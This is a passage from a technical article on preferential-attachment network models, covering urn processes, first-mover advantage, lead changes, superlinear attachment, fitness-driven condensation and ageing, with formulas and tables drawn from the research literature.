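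In the long run, black's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is a 20 percent chance that one colour ends up with more than 90 percent of the balls, a 2 percent chance that one ends up with more than 99 percent, and zero probability that one takes over completely.

The share also settles down, because each new ball changes it less than the one before. With 60 black balls and 40 white, black's long-run share has about a 95 percent chance of being between 50 and 70 percent. With 600 and 400, the range is about 57 to 63 percent. Someone who saw only the later history might conclude that black was the better product by a stable margin, although the colours had equal prospects at the start and the early draws produced black's lead.

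Galashin explains that the degrees of any two nodes in the Barabási–Albert network change just like the numbers of balls in an urn of this kind, if one ignores the steps at which neither node gains a link. The ratio between two old hubs' degrees therefore settles at a random value, while new nodes reduce both hubs' shares of all links towards zero.

The entry of newcomers is what separates the two results, and its rate makes a large difference. In Simon's model, each new item founds a new group with probability ρ. Otherwise it joins an existing group with a chance proportional to that group's size. The first group grows on average at the rate (1 − ρ)x/t, where x is its size and t the total number of items, and so its share falls roughly as $t^{-\rho}$:

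| New items that found a group (ρ) | First group's share at 1 million items | At 1 billion items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 1% | 87% | 81% |

The Barabási–Albert model resembles the first row, since newcomers take half of all new link-ends. In the last row the first group's share also tends to zero, but so slowly that the group would still hold half of all items after about 10³⁰ had been added. If the process started with several groups instead of one, the shares in the table would be roughly their combined shares, which the groups would divide among themselves as in the urn. So if entry is rare enough, an early group can dominate for as long as anyone could observe, even though the theorem that no node keeps a positive share still holds.

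### The advantage of arriving early

Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016), in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, found that the first group in Simon's model is larger than the power law for the other groups would suggest by a factor of about 1/ρ, where ρ is the chance that a step starts a new group. If ρ is 1 percent, the second group appears on average around step 100, when the first already has about 100 members, and growth in proportion to size preserves this ratio. They also showed that a new group's expected wait for its second member is infinite, because its chance of being copied at each step falls as the total grows.

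The first few steps matter just as much for an individual node. If a Barabási–Albert network starts with two linked nodes and the next link goes to the first, that node's expected degree is twice what it would otherwise be, however large the network becomes. Under the square-root law, a node that arrives four times as late as another has half as many links at any later date.

Citation data give this prediction some support. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) calculated how many more citations the first papers in a field should receive than later ones, essentially regardless of content, and compared the results with citations in several fields. The size and duration of the advantage often matched the model closely. However, a small fraction of later papers did much better than predicted, and Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman had earlier looked for such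 an advantage among web sites and found no evidence of one. Differences in fitness, which the basic model leaves out, may explain why some latecomers succeed.

### How often the lead changes

In *Statistics of Lead Changes in Popularity-Driven Systems*, Krapivsky and Redner (2002) compared the proportional rule with purely random attachment. They simulated 100,000 networks, each starting as a chain of three nodes with the first node in the middle and growing to 100,000 nodes.

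| | Proportional attachment | Random attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lead changes | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Largest number in any run | 63 | 16 |
| Chance that the first node leads throughout, as the network grows without limit | about 28% | tends to 0 |

The averages are surprisingly close, but the two rules differ in which nodes take the lead. Under the proportional rule, the leader is one of the ten earliest nodes about 90 percent of the time and falls outside the first thirty less than 1 percent of the time. Most lead changes under this rule are between the same two early nodes. Under random attachment, the lead gradually passes to later nodes, and the leader's average position in the order of arrival grows as about n to the power 0.415.

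Krapivsky and Redner thought that the number of different nodes ever to lead also grows without limit, as the logarithm of network size. Godrèche and colleagues later did a more detailed analysis and found that under proportional attachment this number levels off at an average of about 2.2 for the same starting chain, which fits the theorems on lasting hubs. In both papers, the average number of lead changes keeps growing, by about one for every tenfold increase in network size.

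This is compatible with Galashin's theorem that one node eventually leads forever, because an average can grow without limit even though the count in every history eventually stops growing. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, show this for two equal rivals under the proportional rule. The number of ties is finite with probability one, but the chance of at least n ties falls only as 1/n. Histories with at least ten times as many ties are only about a tenth as common, so the average over all histories is infinite. The chance that the last tie is still to come after t steps falls only as 1/√t, so waiting a hundred times as long cuts it only to a tenth.

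The size of a lead is a better guide to whether it will last than how long it has been held. Antal and colleagues find that a tie in the urn is likely only while the colours differ by no more than about the square root of the total number of balls. At 510 balls to 490, the trailing colour has a roughly even chance of drawing level at some point. At 550 to 450, the chance is about 0.2 percent.

### When a lead lasts for good

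Dereich and Mörters (2008), in *Random networks with sublinear preferential attachment*, found the exact condition for a lasting hub in a closely related model. Write f(k) for the pull of a node of degree k. A lasting hub appears if and only if

$$\sum_{k} \frac{1}{f(k)^2} < \infty.$$

If f(k) is $k^\alpha$, the sum is finite when α is above one half, which is also the threshold for one of Oliveira's two products to take a lasting lead. Proportional attachment, with α = 1, is well above this threshold, and random attachment, with f(k) = 1 and so α = 0, is below it.

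Lodewijks, in *Competition of Connectivity in Evolving Random Trees*, explains the condition by giving each node its own random clock. A node with k links waits an average time of 1/f(k) for its next link, with variance 1/f(k)². The gap between the times at which two nodes reach a given degree is a sum of many small random differences, and its total variance is twice the sum of the 1/f(k)². If that sum stays finite as the degree grows, the gap settles at a nonzero value and one node stays ahead. If the sum is infinite, the gap keeps changing sign and neither node stays ahead.

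This covers any two given nodes, but new nodes keep arriving and might keep taking the lead. Galashin rules this out for the Barabási–Albert model by bounding the chance that a newcomer with one link ever catches up with a node that has A links. The bound falls about as fast as $2^{-A}$. In the urn, the chance is exactly $2^{1-A}$, or about one in a million when A is 21. Because the leader's degree keeps growing as a power of n, these chances have a finite sum over all future newcomers, so only finitely many nodes ever take the lead.

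Banerjee and Bhamidi extend the result from the leader to the top K nodes, for any fixed K. After some step, the group's membership and ranking never change. They also allow newcomers to bring different numbers of links. If α is between one half and 1, a hub's degree grows only as a power of the logarithm of n, and a newcomer may bring more links than the leader has. If newcomers with very many links are common enough, no lasting hub appears. Under the proportional rule, hubs grow much faster, and a lasting hub still appears if the tail of the distribution of links per newcomer falls sufficiently faster than any power law.

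These theorems assume that nodes never disappear. *Preferential Attachment Trees with Vertex Death* (2025) deals with networks in which nodes can die and no single node keeps the highest degree.

### Initial attractiveness

Under the strictly proportional rule, a node without any links could never receive one. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, points out that real nodes always have some chance of being discovered. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin, in *Structure of Growing Networks* (2000), therefore added a constant to each node's pull, its initial attractiveness. With m = 1, let the pull of a node of degree k be k + c. The sum of all pulls is then about (2 + c)t, and the growth equation becomes

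$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \frac{k+c}{(2+c)\,t}, \qquad k_i(t) = (1+c)\left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{1/(2+c)} - c.$$

Repeating the earlier argument about arrival dates gives a tail exponent of τ = 3 + c. The table shows the effect in a network of a million nodes.

| c | τ | Pull of a 100-link node, relative to a newcomer | Links of the oldest node | Its share of link-ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 199 times | about 5,000 | 0.25% |
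| 0 | 3 | 100 times | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 5 | 34 times | about 93 | 0.005% |
| 8 | 11 | 12 times | about 28 | 0.001% |

Adding a positive constant c to each node's link count k helps nodes with few links most, so it weakens the advantage of older nodes. It also makes leads less secure. In simulations by Godrèche and colleagues, the chance that the first node leads throughout drops from 28 percent at c = 0 to 2 percent or less at c = 8. A lasting hub still appears eventually, because k + c is nearly proportional to k once k is large.

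A negative c instead puts newcomers at a disadvantage. As c approaches −1, τ approaches 2 and the pull of a node with one link approaches zero. At the limit, newcomers attract no links and all of them link to the first node, so the network becomes a star with half of all link-ends at its centre. For any c above −1, the oldest node's share still tends to zero as the network grows, although at c = −0.9 it would be about 1.4 percent among a million nodes.

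## Growth faster than in proportion, and the node that takes everything

The Barabási–Albert model produces a lasting hub whose share of all links shrinks towards zero. When the attachment exponent α is above 1, one node's share grows instead, until nearly every other node links to it. Suppose a new node will link to one of two nodes, the first with 100 links and the second with one. The first is 100 times as likely to get the link if α is 1, 251 times as likely if α is 1.2, and 10,000 times as likely if α is 2.

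### From below 1 to above 2

In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz calculated how degrees develop for every value of α when each new node adds one link. A node's followers are the later nodes that link to it. Its own link to an earlier node also counts towards its degree, so a node of degree 3 has two followers. The last column of the table shows how much the largest hub grows when the network grows from a million nodes to a trillion.

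| α | Degrees | Largest hub grows as | From a million to a trillion nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | High degrees rarer than under any power law | a power of log n | 4 times (at α = 0.5) |
| Exactly 1 | Power law | √n | 1,000 times |
| Between 1 and 2 | Nearly all nodes have one link | n | 1 million times |
| Above 2 | All but a finite number of nodes have one link | n | 1 million times |

The power law appears only at the boundary between slower and faster than proportional growth, and there its exponent depends on small details. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner changed only the rate at which nodes with a single link attract new links. Halving that rate lowers the tail exponent τ from 3 to about 2.6.

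A short calculation shows why 1 and 2 are the boundaries. Suppose one hub already has nearly all of the n links, so that its pull is about $n^\alpha$. The other nodes have about one link each and a combined pull of about n. The chance that the next newcomer misses the hub is then roughly

$$\frac{n}{n^{\alpha}} = n^{1-\alpha}.$$

This tends to zero when α is above 1. Adding it up over all steps gives the number of newcomers that have not linked to the hub so far, which is about $n^{2-\alpha}/(2-\alpha)$ for α between 1 and 2. At α = 1.5, about 2,000 of the first million newcomers do not link to the hub. When α is above 2, the sum stays finite however long the network grows, so after some point every newcomer links to the hub.

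Above 2 there is even a positive chance that the first node gets every link there ever is. As long as it has all N links, the next newcomer chooses it with probability $N^\alpha/(N + N^\alpha)$, and multiplying these probabilities gives

$$P = \prod_{N=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+N^{1-\alpha}}.$$

The chance that the first node gets every link, however large the network grows, is about 11 percent at α = 2.5 and 27 percent at α = 3. At α = 2, the chance that it gets all of the first n links is exactly 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

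### A proof with clocks

The calculation above starts from a hub that already dominates, so it doesn't show whether one must emerge. Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* presents a short proof for a fixed set of any number of competitors. Kostya and Raya Khanin had proved the result earlier, in a model of neuron growth. We again consider two products, A and B, that compete for customers, and now write their returns exponent β as α.

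1. Give each product its own independent random clock, as Lodewijks did for nodes. With j customers, a product waits an average of $1/j^\alpha$ for the next one. The waits follow the exponential distribution, which has no memory, so the time already spent waiting does not affect the time still to come.
2. If A has a customers and B has b, A's clock rings first with probability $a^\alpha/(a^\alpha + b^\alpha)$. This is exactly the rule for the next customer's choice, so the order in which the clocks ring reproduces the original competition.
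3. A product that starts with one customer needs an average time of $1 + 1/2^\alpha + 1/3^\alpha + \dots$ to pass through every size. When α is above 1 this sum is finite. It is 1.64 at α = 2, 2.61 at α = 1.5 and about 10.6 at α = 1.1. Each product would therefore reach infinity at a finite moment.
4. The two moments are continuous random quantities, so the chance that they coincide is zero. Suppose A's comes first. By then A has gained infinitely many customers and B only a finite number. Every customer in the competition arrives before that moment, so B gains no more after its last one.

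When α is 1 or less, the sum in step 3 is infinite, so neither product's customer count reaches infinity in finite time, and both products keep gaining customers forever.

The same test works for rules that are not powers. By Iyer's general theorem, if a rival of size n attracts newcomers in proportion to F(n), one rival ends up with all but a finite number of newcomers exactly when the sum of 1/F(n) is finite. If F(n) is n log n, the rule that Metcalfe's critics proposed for the value of a network, the sum is infinite and every rival keeps growing. If F(n) is n(log n)², the sum is finite and all but one rival eventually stop growing. The boundary between these two outcomes therefore lies only slightly above proportional growth.

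### Early luck and later leads

The proof guarantees a winner without identifying it. If A and B start with one customer each, they have equal chances. The clocks also give A's chances after it has pulled ahead:

| Customers of A and B | A ends up with the larger share, α = 1 | A takes everything, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 75% | 88% |
| 3 and 1 | 87.5% | 98% |

At α = 2, two customers can nearly decide a competition for millions of customers, because the first wait is long and uncertain, while later waits are short and their total varies little. The first wait accounts for 92 percent of the variance in the time a product needs to reach infinitely many customers.

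If the products are still level when both are large, either can still take over. In *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, Oliveira shows that a lead comparable to the square root of the products' size gives the leader an advantage but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Suppose α is 1.5 and B has a million customers. If A has 1,001,000, then by the clock argument it has about an 84 percent chance of taking over. If A has 1,003,000, its chance is about 99.9 percent, although its share of customers is only 50.07 percent.

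Larger leads are safer. In the paper on the onset of dominance, Oliveira proves that once the total number of customers is large, a product with 52 percent of them almost never falls back to 51 percent. In *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, Oliveira and Spencer calculated that if the trailing product has a fixed share below one half, its chance of ever winning falls exponentially with the number of customers so far, so doubling the total at the same shares roughly squares the chance.

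But a clear leader may take a long time to appear. After n customers, the chance that the eventual loser still has, say, 40 percent of them falls only as $n^{1-\alpha}$. At α = 1.5, a hundred times as many customers cut this chance to a tenth, but at α = 1.15 they only halve it. The chance that the loser's final total exceeds n customers falls as the same power of n. For α between 1 and 2, the average final total is therefore infinite, even though the loser stops at a finite number in every history.

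### The nodes around the winner

In a growing network, each new node starts its own clock. Oliveira and Spencer proved in *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment* that one node still reaches infinity first and that every other node stops at a finite degree. Their theorem also describes how large those finite degrees get.

When the winner gains its i-th follower, the time left before it reaches infinity is about

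$$\frac{1}{(\alpha-1)\,i^{\alpha-1}}.$$

The new follower can attract followers only in that time. At α = 1.6, the winner's millionth follower has about 0.0004 units left, while a node waits one unit on average for its first follower. Its chance of getting one is about 1 in 2,400, and its chance of getting two is about 1 in 4 million. In general, the chance of getting k followers falls as $i^{-k(\alpha-1)}$. The sum of these chances over all i is finite when k(α − 1) is above 1, that is, when

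$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{1}{k}.$$

Above this threshold only finitely many nodes ever get k or more followers. The exact results are:

| α | Nodes other than the winner |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | Only finitely many get any followers |
| Between 1.5 and 2 | Only finitely many get two or more |
| Between 1.33 and 1.5 | Only finitely many get three or more |
| 1.15 | Only finitely many get seven or more |

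At α = 1.6, then, the winner has infinitely many followers with no followers of their own and infinitely many with exactly one. The rest of the network is finite and irregular, left over from the period before the winner pulled ahead. Oliveira and Spencer show that this finite part can take any shape, and that any node in it has a positive chance of being the winner. A node that joins late can therefore take over, though its chance may be tiny.

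For the sizes of these groups, Sethuraman and Venkataramani, in *On the Growth of a Superlinear Preferential Attachment Scheme*, proved exact limits. After some finite but random time the same node always has the highest degree, and the fraction of the network that links to it tends to 1. The number of nodes with exactly one follower grows as

$$\frac{n^{2-\alpha}}{2-\alpha}$$

for α between 1 and 2, which confirms the rough calculation above. At α = 1.6 this is 2.5 times n to the power 0.4, or about 630 nodes in a network of a million and about 10,000 in a network of a billion. Chance moves the first figure by only about 25 in either direction. At α = 2 the number grows as the natural logarithm of n, which gives about 14 nodes among a million.

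One node wins only if each newcomer brings just one link. Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008), in *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment*, let each newcomer link to m different nodes. For α above 1, nearly every node ends up linked to the same m hubs. With m = 2 and α = 1.6, their formulas imply that in a network of a million nodes, each of the two hubs would be linked to all but about 1,400 nodes, and the hubs' degrees would differ by around 50. If every customer used exactly two services, the same strong preference for larger services would produce two winners of almost equal size.

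### Takeover beyond any realistic size

These theorems describe a network that grows without limit, and Krapivsky and Krioukov question how much we can learn from them about real networks. Zhou and Mondragón had built a model of the internet with α at about 1.15 and two or three links for each new node. Krapivsky and Krioukov set out to explain why it matched the real network's power law and many of its other properties, even though no power law can survive in the limit when α is above 1.

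They resolved the puzzle by estimating how large a network must be before the limit becomes visible. With two links per newcomer and α = 1.15, nearly all nodes should eventually have degree 2, so the share of nodes with degree 3 should shrink to nothing. Their formulas give these values:

| Nodes | Share with degree 3, two links per newcomer | Share with degree 3, one link per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
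| 10,000 (about the internet's size in their study) | 98% | 24% |
| 10 billion | 12% | 0.4% |
| Needed for a share of 1% | about 10¹⁷ | about 10⁸ |

The 98 percent figure contradicts the formula's assumption that degree-3 nodes are rare, so a network of 10,000 nodes is still far from the limit. The other values are also rough, because the formula keeps only its leading term and the omitted terms matter most when α is close to 1. But simulations also suggest that even larger networks are far from the limit. In networks of up to 100,000 nodes with two links per new node, the share of degree-3 nodes didn't visibly fall at α = 1.15 or even 1.23.

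So at exponents slightly above 1, a takeover can be mathematically certain yet irrelevant to any network that will ever exist. The deterministic growth equation gave a similar reason for caution about exponents of this size. This objection weakens as α rises. At α = 1.6, with one link per newcomer, fewer than one node in a thousand has even one follower by the time the network has a million nodes.

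The same slowness makes α hard to infer from a single snapshot. A power law in today's data is compatible with a slow approach to a takeover, but also with α below 1, since Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz found that for α between about 0.8 and 1 the distribution barely changes for degrees up to 1,000. The close match to the internet does not establish that its α is above 1 either. Krapivsky and Krioukov attribute much of the match to the fact that the model reproduces how densely the largest nodes link to one another, which constrains many of the network's other properties. They end by asking, without answering, whether the power law in personal wealth might also be a stage on the way to greater concentration.

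### When newcomers settle for a neighbour

A takeover can also fail for a reason unrelated to size. The models so far assume that a newcomer links to exactly the node it has chosen. Zhao, Maga and colleagues relax this assumption in *Quantum preferential attachment* (2025). Their main example is a future quantum internet, in which two users can communicate securely through an intermediate node without a direct fibre between them. They also mention trainees who join a laboratory because of its famous head but learn mostly from another senior member.

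In their model, a newcomer picks a target with probability proportional to its degree raised to the power α. It then links to one node chosen with equal probability from the target and the target's neighbours. A target with d links therefore gets the new link with probability 1/(d + 1). When a hub with 999 links is the target, it gets the new link only once in a thousand times, and otherwise one of its neighbours gets it.

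This changes the outcome in every regime, and the power law at α = 1 disappears. In simulations, the distribution for any α up to 1 is broad and hardly depends on α. It falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential. The largest hub grows only as about the cube of the logarithm of network size.

Above 1, the network develops three tiers: one top node, a set of well-connected nodes around it, and a large majority with few links. A balance between the upper two tiers determines their sizes. Let the top node have D links and each of its neighbours about d, so that the network has roughly N = Dd nodes. The top node gains mainly when a newcomer targets one of its D neighbours, each with pull $d^\alpha$, and then moves on to the top node, which happens about once in d times. Its gain is proportional to

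$$D\,d^{\alpha-1}.$$

A neighbour gains mainly when a newcomer targets the top node, with pull $D^\alpha$, and then moves on to that particular neighbour, about once in D times. Its gain is proportional to $D^{\alpha-1}$. If both tiers grow at the same percentage rate, $d^{\alpha-1}$ equals $D^{\alpha-1}/d$, so d equals $D^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. Putting this into N = Dd gives

$$D = N^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)}.$$

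The exponent is below 1 for every α above 1, so the fraction of the network that links to the top node tends to zero. The exponent also falls as α rises, whereas a stronger preference for size usually has the opposite effect. The table omits constant factors, so its values show only orders of magnitude.

| α | Top node's degree grows as | Fraction linked to it, 1 million nodes | 1 billion nodes |
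|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | N to the power 0.75 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | N to the power 0.67 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | N to the power 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| No upper limit | √N | 0.1% | 0.003% |

In the last row, newcomers always target the node with the most links, which produces about √N hubs with about √N links each. The lead changes among these hubs infinitely often, so there isn't even a lasting leader.

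Zhao and colleagues proved the growth law for a variant in which the newcomer always moves on to a neighbour. For the main model, the law is still a conjecture. Simulations of up to 100,000 nodes support it except when α is close to 1, where the networks are too small to show the limit.

In another variant, newcomers move on to a neighbour with a fixed probability of one half, whatever the target's degree. This is too little redirection to prevent a takeover in simulations at α = 2, which again produce a hub whose degree grows in proportion to the network. However large that hub becomes, half of the newcomers that target it still link to it, whereas in the main model only about one in a million would link to a hub with a million links.

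## Unequal quality, ageing and the latecomer's chance

In the models so far, every node has the same intrinsic appeal, so nodes differ only in their arrival date, links and luck. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, objected that some web pages and research papers quickly overtake much older ones. They therefore gave each node a fixed fitness η, drawn at random on arrival, which could represent the content of a page or the quality of a product. A new node links to an existing node of degree k with probability proportional to ηk.

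### How a latecomer overtakes

With one link per newcomer, the argument behind the square-root law now gives

$$k_i(t) = \left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{\eta_i/C},$$

where C is a constant that depends on how fitness varies across the network. If every node has fitness 1, C is 2 and the square-root law returns. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is about 1.255, so the links of a node with fitness 0.5 grow as t to the power 0.40 and those of a node with fitness 0.9 as t to the power 0.72. Bianconi and Barabási's simulations agreed closely with these exponents.

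Suppose the tenth node has fitness 0.5 and the thousandth has fitness 0.9.

| Nodes in the network | Links of the older node | Links of the latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 5 |
| 316,000 | 62 | 62 |
| 100 million | 615 | 3,850 |

The fitter node always overtakes the less fit one eventually, but this can take a very long time if its advantage is small. If the latecomer's fitness were 0.6 instead of 0.9, it would catch up only when the network had about 10 trillion nodes. Even after overtaking the older node, the latecomer doesn't dominate the network, because its exponent is below 1 and so its share of all links shrinks even as its lead grows.

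### The Bose gas and the missing links

Counting links gives the value of C. Averaged over all arrival dates, a node of fitness η has received η/(C − η) links from later nodes. Each newcomer brings one link, so the average over all nodes has to be 1:

$$\int \rho(\eta)\,\frac{\eta}{C-\eta}\,d\eta = 1,$$

where ρ(η) is the distribution of fitness.

Bianconi and Barabási (2001), in *Bose-Einstein Condensation in Complex Networks*, recognised this as the equation for a Bose gas, a gas of quantum particles in which any number of particles can share an energy level. Nodes correspond to energy levels and links to particles. They gave each node the energy −T ln η, where T acts as temperature, so the fittest nodes have the lowest energies. η/(C − η) then becomes the standard formula for the number of particles on a level. In a cold enough Bose gas, a fixed fraction of the particles collects in the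 lowest level, which physicists call Bose–Einstein condensation. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* stresses that condensation in the network is completely classical, but the same equation can fail to have a solution in both systems.

Let the highest possible fitness be 1. C cannot fall below 1, because the fittest nodes would then gain links faster than the network grows. If nodes near the maximum are rare enough, the left side of the equation stays below 1 even at C = 1, leaving some links unaccounted for. Those links must be on nodes whose fitness is arbitrarily close to the maximum. If nodes near the maximum were common, they would compete for the same links and keep C above 1.

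For example, if the distribution of fitness is $(h+1)(1-\eta)^h$, fit nodes become rarer as h increases. At C = 1 the integral equals 1/h, so condensation occurs when h is above 1, and the condensate receives a fraction 1 − 1/h of all new links. At h = 2 the average fitness is 0.25, only one node in a thousand has a fitness above 0.9, and half of all new links go to the condensate. At h = 0, where fitness is spread evenly, no condensate forms.

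Bianconi and Barabási named three phases. In the "first-mover-wins" phase, all nodes are equally fit and the oldest have the most links. In the "fit-get-rich" phase, fitness varies and the equation has a solution. Fitter nodes overtake older ones, but the largest share of links still tends to zero as the network grows. In the "winner-takes-all" phase, the equation has no solution, and they expected the fittest node to keep a fixed fraction of all links however large the network becomes. Mathematicians later proved that the links the equation leaves unaccounted for exist, but they did not prove that one node keeps them.

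### One node better than all the rest

A lasting winner does appear if one node is better than all others and no later node can match it. Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks*, worked out this case. Take the basic tree, in which each newcomer brings one link and τ is 3, and make one node g times as attractive as any other node of the same degree. When this node has k links and the network has t nodes, the combined pull of all nodes is about 2t + (g − 1)k, and so

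$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \frac{g\,k}{2t + (g-1)\,k}.$$

As long as k is small compared with t, the right side is close to gk/(2t), and k grows as $t^{g/2}$. If g is below 2, k grows more slowly than the network, and the node's share tends to zero. An ordinary old node's links grow at only half the network's percentage rate, so a node has to be twice as attractive to keep up.

If g is above 2, the node outgrows the network until its own pull becomes a large part of the total. Its degree then settles at a fixed fraction s of the number of nodes. Putting k = st into the equation gives

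$$s = \frac{g\,s}{2 + (g-1)\,s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{g-2}{g-1}.$$

This is the node's long-run share of new links. The share does not depend on when the node arrived, but the time needed to reach it does. The last column below comes from solving the same equation for the thousandth node to arrive, which starts with a single link.

| g | Long-run share of new links | Network size when the node is linked to half that fraction of all nodes |
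|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | – |
| 2.5 | 33% | about 25 trillion |
| 3 | 50% | about 500 million |
| 5 | 75% | about 165,000 |
| 10 | 89% | about 11,000 |

A newcomer three times as good as everyone else will therefore eventually win half of all new links, but the network may first have to grow larger than any real one. For a newcomer ten times as good, the network has to grow only about elevenfold.

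For other tail exponents, the threshold is

$$g_c = \tau - 1,$$

and above it the share of new links is $(g-g_c)/(g-1)$, provided that newcomers still bring one link each. With τ = 2.1, a node only 20 percent more attractive than the others would end up with half of all new links, whereas with τ = 5 a node must be more than four times as attractive to keep any positive share. The more strongly links attract further links, the smaller the difference in quality that can produce a lasting winner. If newcomers ignored degree altogether, no advantage, however large, would be enough.

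The last part of the approach is also slow. The gap between the node's share and its long-run share shrinks as t to the power $-(g-g_c)/g$. With τ = 3, the network must grow a thousandfold to cut the gap to a tenth at g = 3, and a hundred-thousandfold at g = 2.5. In the example with τ = 2.1 and g = 1.2, it must grow a trillionfold.

The winner also makes large hubs rarer among the other nodes, whose tail exponent rises from τ to 1 + g. At g = 3, the oldest ordinary node in a network of a million nodes has about 100 links instead of 1,000. Dorogovtsev and Mendes jokingly compare this to one person capturing the world and leaving wealth more fairly distributed among everybody else.

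If several nodes are equally strong, together they receive the same total share as one such node would alone. Their links grow at equal percentage rates, so early chance events determine how they divide that share, as in the Pólya urn. If their strengths differ, only the strongest keeps a positive share, though a slight advantage may again take a very long time to matter.

### A permanent winner or a succession

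In Bianconi and Barabási's model, by contrast, a fitter node can always arrive later. *First to Market is not Everything* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) gave the first rigorous proof of the model's three phases and renamed the last one "innovation-pays-off", because in that phase every current leader eventually loses ground to later nodes. Whatever the highest fitness in the network at a given moment, nodes up to that fitness receive less than all of the new links in the long run, because the integral at C = 1 is below 1. The rest must go to fitter nodes, which all arrive after that moment.

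This left open whether one node at a time might hold a positive share. Godrèche and Luck (2010), in *On leaders and condensates in a growing network*, simulated the model and concluded that several nodes do, and that their sizes fluctuate forever. In one strongly condensed case, they estimated that the leader is linked on average to 46 percent of all nodes and the runner-up to 10 percent. Dereich, Mailler and Mörters (2016), in *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes*, then proved that the largest node's share of the links tends to zero. The condensate is a growing group of very fit nodes. The proof requires the number of nodes near the maximum fitness to fall roughly as a power of the distance to that maximum. This condition covers both the distribution used above and the one Godrèche and Luck simulated.

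The simulations were misleading because turnover is so slow. The leader needs a high fitness, which is more likely to turn up after many nodes have arrived, but it also needs time to grow. In a network of n nodes, the best compromise is a node that arrived at about position $(\ln n)^{h+1}$, ignoring constant factors. At h = 2 this is about 2,600 in a network of a million nodes and 21,000 in a network of a trillion. Godrèche and Luck found that the number of different leaders grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. With their distribution, growth from a million nodes to a billion adds less than one new leader on average. No node keeps the lead forever in this model, unlike in the Barabási–Albert model, but an observer could easily mistake the current leader for a permanent one.

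### Choosing among several candidates

Newcomers may also compare a few options before they choose. Suppose each newcomer draws r candidates, with probability proportional to degree, and links to the fittest. Only the order of fitness matters, so a slightly fitter node wins every direct comparison.

The condition for condensation follows from a short calculation. Let y be the share of link-ends held by nodes outside the very top of the fitness range. The newcomer links to one of these only if all r candidates come from outside the top, which has probability $y^r$. Each step adds two link-ends, and the newcomer's own is almost certainly outside the top as well. For y to stay constant,

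$$2y = 1 + y^r.$$

One solution is always y = 1, where the top holds nothing. A lower solution, which describes a condensate, exists only if r is at least 3.

| Candidates (r) | Share of new links going to the condensate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 96% |

Haslegrave, Jordan and Yarrow (2019), in *Condensation in preferential attachment models with location-based choice*, proved the exact threshold for a more general rule in which a constant c, the initial attractiveness, is added to each node's degree when newcomers draw candidates. Condensation occurs if and only if

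$$c < r - 2.$$

Three candidates are enough to concentrate the links at c = 0, but it takes five at c = 2, where degree has less effect on which nodes become candidates. Comparing more options concentrates the links because a few nodes are then likely to appear in almost every comparison and win it.

Under this rule, a single node holds a positive share only for a time. *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness* (Freeman and Jordan, 2020) calculates when these nodes arrive. The dominant node in a network of $n$ nodes typically arrived at around position $n^{(r-2)/r}$. With three candidates ($r = 3$), that is about the 100th node in a network of a million and about the 10,000th in a network of a trillion. The next dominant node may therefore be present but small for a long time before it becomes dominant.

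The outcome is different if newcomers choose the candidate with the most links instead of the fittest one. Freeman and Jordan report a proof by Malyshkin and Paquette that one lasting hub then emerges, and that it keeps a positive share of the links when there are at least three candidates. With two candidates, the hub's degree grows only as n/log n.

Haslegrave and colleagues also let newcomers choose a candidate from the middle of the ranking, like voters who avoid both extremes. When newcomers choose the middle of three candidates, condensation requires c to be below −1/2. The condensate can then form around a single lasting hub at a random position. A fitter node can always arrive later, but once a hub holds many of the links, it largely determines where the middle lies, so a newcomer cannot easily displace it by being more moderate. If newcomers are equally likely to choose the second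 or the sixth of seven candidates, two condensates can coexist, which Haslegrave and colleagues compare to an election between two parties.

The rules that produce condensation therefore lead to different kinds of winner:

| Rule | Who holds the positive share |
|---|---|
| One node more than τ − 1 times as attractive as all others | That node, permanently |
| Random fitness multiplies degree, and very fit nodes are rare | A changing group, with each member's share tending to zero |
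| Fittest of three or more candidates | Single nodes, each for a limited time |
| Best-connected of three or more candidates | One lasting hub |
| Middle-ranked candidate, if c is low enough | Sometimes a lasting hub, sometimes a changing group |

### Ageing

In all these models, a node's fitness never changes. Dorogovtsev and Mendes let a node's pull decline with age by multiplying its degree by its age to the power −a. When a is below 1, the oldest nodes still have the most links, although they gain them more slowly and τ rises above 3. As a approaches 1, their growth exponent falls to zero, and above 1 the network becomes chain-like, without large hubs. Fountoulakis and Iyer (2021), in *Condensation phenomena in preferential attachment trees with neighbourhood influence*, describe similar results in later work that combines fitness with ageing, where high degrees follow either a power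 law or an exponential decline, depending on how strong the ageing is.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined preferential attachment, fitness and ageing in a model of the citations that a scientific paper receives, and researchers have since fitted the same equation to open AI models. The number of citations t days after publication is

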